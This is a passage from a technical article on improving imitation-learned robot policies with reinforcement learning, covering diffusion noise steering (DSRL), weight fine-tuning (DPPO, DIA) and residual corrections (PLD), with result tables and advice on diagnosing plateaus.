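Many values of the noise $w$ can give almost the same action, a problem called noise aliasing. An algorithm that learns how good each $w$ is separately wastes trials relearning the same thing. DSRL's more efficient version trains one critic, $Q^{A}(s,a)$, on actions the robot has executed. It then trains a second critic, $Q^{W}(s,w)$, to match the first by sampling noise, running the frozen policy on a computer and looking up the first critic's value for the resulting action. On the simulated Square task, this halved the number of samples needed.

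π0 needs another shortcut, because a 50-step chunk with 32 numbers per step takes 1,600 noise values. Wagenmaker and colleagues have the small policy choose 32 and repeat them for every step. Success on a simulated Libero task that π0's fine-tuning data didn't include still rose from about 20% to almost 100%, after about 10,000 samples.

The results on real arms took little practice:

| Task | Before | After | Practice episodes |
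|---|---|---|---|
| Cube into bowl, policy trained on 10 demonstrations | 2/10 | 9/10 | about 40 |
| Turning on a toaster, π0 | 5/20 | 18/20 | 80 |
| Spoon onto plate, π0 | 15/20 | 19/20 | 65 |

The first two improvements are far too large to be chance, but the third could be luck. On the cube task, a standard method that learns a new policy from the same demonstrations and its own practice failed all ten trials, even when a person stepped in to correct it.

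DSRL can remove many of the faults that a policy copies from a weak operator. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained separate starting policies on robomimic's "better", "okay" and "worse" recordings of the Can task. DSRL did worse only when it started from the policy trained on the "worse" recordings. Even then, it soon reached the same success rate as the others, though the robot still took slightly longer to finish. Training the starting policy on all three groups gave no further benefit, so more varied demonstrations didn't make steering easier, at least on this easy task.

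The robot can still perform only the actions that the frozen policy produces for some noise value. If every operator carried the mug at half speed, there may be no noise value that produces a faster carry. Wagenmaker and colleagues also cap each noise value, usually at 1 to 3 standard deviations from zero, because the policy is unreliable on noise it was not trained on. They warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may produce too few different actions to choose from, and they have no way to measure this in advance. Posterior behavioural cloning helps DSRL because it widens the range of actions the policy can produce.

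Work on steering has continued in 2026, including the humanoid method HAF. *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARBRID, which replaces DSRL's two critics with one. It learns a set of features $\phi(s,a)$ that describe what an action does, and gives each noise value the features of the action it produces. The critic therefore gives the same estimate to noise values that lead to the same action. Liang and colleagues report up to two to three times the performance of competing methods on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. Better critics make the search more efficient, but a method that only chooses noise is still limited to the actions that the frozen policy can produce.

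### Changing the policy's weights

To go further, reinforcement learning can update the generative policy itself. Most such algorithms need the probability of the action that the robot took, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy. DPPO gets around this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. A single step is a draw from a Gaussian, whose density has a simple formula. With $x_{t,0}$ as the starting noise at time $t$ and $x_{t,K}=a_t$ as the finished action, the gradient of the expected return is

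$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t,k+1}\mid s_t,x_{t,k})\,A(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

When an action's advantage $A$ is positive, training makes every denoising step that led to it more likely. DPPO also multiplies the advantage by a factor that depends only on the step's position in the denoising sequence.

Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DIA* that this spreads the credit badly. When the arm has to reach around a kettle, a few denoising steps settle whether it goes left or right, and the rest only refine the path. DIA trains a second value function, $V_k(s_t,x_{t,k})$, to predict the return from a partly denoised action. The change in this prediction from one denoising step to the next shows how much that step helped. DIA combines these changes with the usual advantage at half strength.

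Sohal and colleagues examined this value function on a task where the arm moves past obstacles. They started 400 denoising runs from the same noise and split them into two equal groups by how far left or right the finished action chunk steered. The predicted value was 0.69 for every run at the start. Ten steps later, it averaged 0.72 for the left-hand group and −0.28 for the right-hand group. During training, the policy switched from always passing on the right to always passing on the left within nine updates, while the policy trained with DPPO kept passing on the right.

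The clearest differences came from the simulated kitchen. Three datasets differ in how often people completed all four target subtasks, and the last two columns show how many subtasks the robot completed on average after fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Demonstrations with all four subtasks | DPPO | DIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17 of 17 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Partial | 17 of 551 | 3.30 | 3.79 |
| Mixed | none of about 550 | 3.00 | 3.71 |

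On the Mixed data, DIA completed the whole task 69% of the time, while the cloned policy and DPPO never did. This shows that changing the weights can stop a policy from repeating the order of subtasks in its demonstrations. It is not the only way, since SPiRL had learned to complete four subtasks from the same data in 2020 with frozen skills. The kitchen starts in the same arrangement every time, apart from some sensor noise, so a robot that has to navigate a changing scene would have a harder problem.

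On Transport, DIA and DPPO succeeded about equally often (91% and 90%), but the median run took 21% less time with DIA. When Sohal and colleagues replaced DIA's extra signal with random numbers of the same size, the training reward fell from 375 to 299, below DPPO's 318, so the benefit came from the information in the signal.

All this takes far more practice than steering. According to the published settings, one kitchen run used 40 simulators for 600 rounds, or 24,000 episodes, which would take a real robot about eight days at ten commands a second, even without resets. A furniture-assembly run used about a million episodes. DIA has been tested only in simulation, and Sohal and colleagues didn't compare it with DSRL. In the DSRL paper's simulated tests, DSRL needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than competing methods, including DPPO.

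π*0.6, which retrains its weights on labelled rollouts, needed only hundreds of episodes per round, but with human corrections on some tasks and a much larger starting model.

### Adding a learned correction

Residual reinforcement learning leaves the copied policy frozen and adds a small correction to its action:

$$a=a_b+a_\delta,\qquad a_\delta\in[-\xi,\xi].$$

Here $a_b$ is the frozen policy's action, $a_\delta$ comes from a small network that sees both the state and $a_b$, and $\xi$ limits the size of the correction. Unlike noise steering, adding a correction can produce an action that nobody demonstrated. If operators carried the mug at half speed, a correction of up to 0.1 allows 60% of full speed, and a correction of up to 0.5 allows full speed.

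A correction kept within a small limit can't reverse a decision, though. If the policy heads for the cupboard at half speed, a correction of 0.1 only slows it to 40% of full speed. The arm still reaches the cupboard, where the frozen policy grasps the handle as usual. Residuals are therefore better suited to correcting errors of position, speed and force than a wrong choice of subtask.

Results depend heavily on the algorithm that learns the correction. In Sohal and colleagues' tests, ResiP, an earlier residual method, succeeded 76% of the time on Square and 50% on Transport, while DPPO succeeded 98% and 90% of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that ResiP barely improved π0.

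Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, had much better results with π0. Their method, PLD, trains a correction for each task and then teaches the results to the VLA:

1. Run the frozen VLA and save its successful rollouts, 50 per task in their comparison with other methods.
2. Train a critic on those rollouts, then train the correction with equal amounts of saved and new experience, gradually adjusting $\xi$.
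3. Let the VLA act alone for a random number of steps, then switch on the correction and record how it finishes the task.
4. Fine-tune the VLA on these recordings by ordinary supervised learning.

The random start in step 3 matters because the corrected policy is fast and consistent, so recordings of it alone would cover few of the states the VLA reaches. Switching from the VLA to the corrected policy partway through also records how to recover from the VLA's mistakes.

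The corrected policies exceeded 95% success on each of more than 120 tasks after training for up to 250,000 simulated steps (about seven hours at ten commands a second). Fine-tuning on recordings of these policies raised π0's average success rate over three parts of LIBERO from 93.4% to 97.2%, and OpenVLA's from 91.8% to 99.2%. Xiao and colleagues also report 100% success on real arms, including an hour of repeatedly inserting and removing a graphics card without anyone resetting the scene.

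The last step is behaviour cloning again, with a corrected policy as the demonstrator. If that policy has learned to trigger the success sensor without completing the task, the VLA will copy that behaviour. Someone should therefore watch a sample of the recordings before fine-tuning on them.

### Comparing the methods

The amounts of practice in this table come from different tasks and robots, so they show only the rough scale.

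| Method | What can change | Fault that remains | Practice reported | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL, SUPE | Choice of skill | Support gaps within a skill | Under 1 million steps (SPiRL, simulated maze) | Repeating unsafe movements from the data |
| PARROT | Choice of noise for each action | In practice, actions missing from the data | Thousands of simulated trials per task | Unsafe exploration at extreme noise values |
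| Skill-Critic | Choice of skill and, at a price, its actions | Support gaps that need large corrections | Simulation only | Forgetting what a skill used to do |
| DSRL | Choice of noise for each chunk | Most support gaps | 40 to 150 episodes on real arms | Wasted practice if the policy is too narrow |
| DPPO, DIA | Weights of the policy | Support gaps that exploration never crosses | 24,000 to about 1 million simulated episodes | Forgetting other tasks, exploiting the reward |
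| Residual (PLD) | Correction up to a limit | Support gaps wider than the limit | Up to 250,000 simulated steps per task | Unsafe exploration, especially early on |

Any of these methods can reduce variation suboptimality, because the copied behaviour already includes the better action. When a diffusion or flow policy fumbles occasionally, noise steering is the natural first choice, since it takes little practice and the engineer can switch it off. A residual is a better choice when every demonstration is slow or slightly off target. Changing the weights makes most sense when a good simulator is available and the other methods have failed to fix the fault.

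The limits also protect against a badly designed reward. Suppose the sensor checks only whether the mug is inside the cupboard. A policy whose weights are free to change may learn to throw the mug in because that is quickest. A noise-steered policy is much less likely to do so unless some operator threw the mug during the demonstrations. In that case, steering could make the policy throw it every time instead of occasionally.

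Unsafe exploration is a more immediate concern with residuals. Xiao and colleagues saw the success rate drop at first as the correction began to move the robot away from the VLA's behaviour. On real hardware, an engineer can start with a small $\xi$ and separately limit the arm's speed and force.

Whichever method the engineer uses, the policy must practise in varied conditions to unlearn correlations copied from the demonstrations. If a policy has learned to reach left of the sink regardless of where the mug is, and the mug is always left of the sink during practice, the reward will not correct the habit.

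### Finding the cause of a plateau

When success stops rising, the cause may be the limit on departing from the copied behaviour, the reward or the critic. A plateau at the demonstrators' own level isn't enough to show that the limit is the cause. On the Mixed kitchen data, where no demonstration completed more than three of the four subtasks, DPPO stopped at an average of 3.00. DIA started from the same cloned policy, with the same freedom to change its weights, and exceeded that average by assigning credit better.

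The most useful evidence is one rollout that beats the plateau, which a person can usually record by teleoperation. With it, an engineer can check each possible cause:

1. **The reward.** Score the better rollout with the reward that the robot trains on. If it scores no higher than the robot's usual runs, the robot has no reason to improve.
2. **The model's range.** For a skill model, encode the better rollout, decode it again and run the result on the robot. For a noise-steered policy, sample a thousand chunks at the point where the two behaviours separate, and look for one close to the person's. PARROT can compute the required noise directly. If nothing comes close, or the noise lies far outside the allowed range, the plateau comes from the prior.
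3. **The penalty.** Add up the reward and the KL cost of the better rollout separately. If it earns more reward but a lower total, $\alpha$ is too high.
4. **The critic.** If the model can produce the better action, and its total is higher even after the penalty, compare the critic's values for that action and the usual one. A critic that prefers the usual one is wrong, perhaps only because it has never trained on the alternative. Adding the better rollout to its training data is a cheap test.

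It also helps to log how close the policy's noise values or corrections come to their limit. Values at the limit in states where runs fail are a strong sign that the limit is too tight, especially if the success rate rises after the engineer loosens it slightly. If the corrections stay small and the robot still fails, loosening the limit probably won't help.

When the model can't produce an action at all, as with PARROT's grasp-only prior, a few demonstrations of that action will probably help more than thousands of further rollouts.
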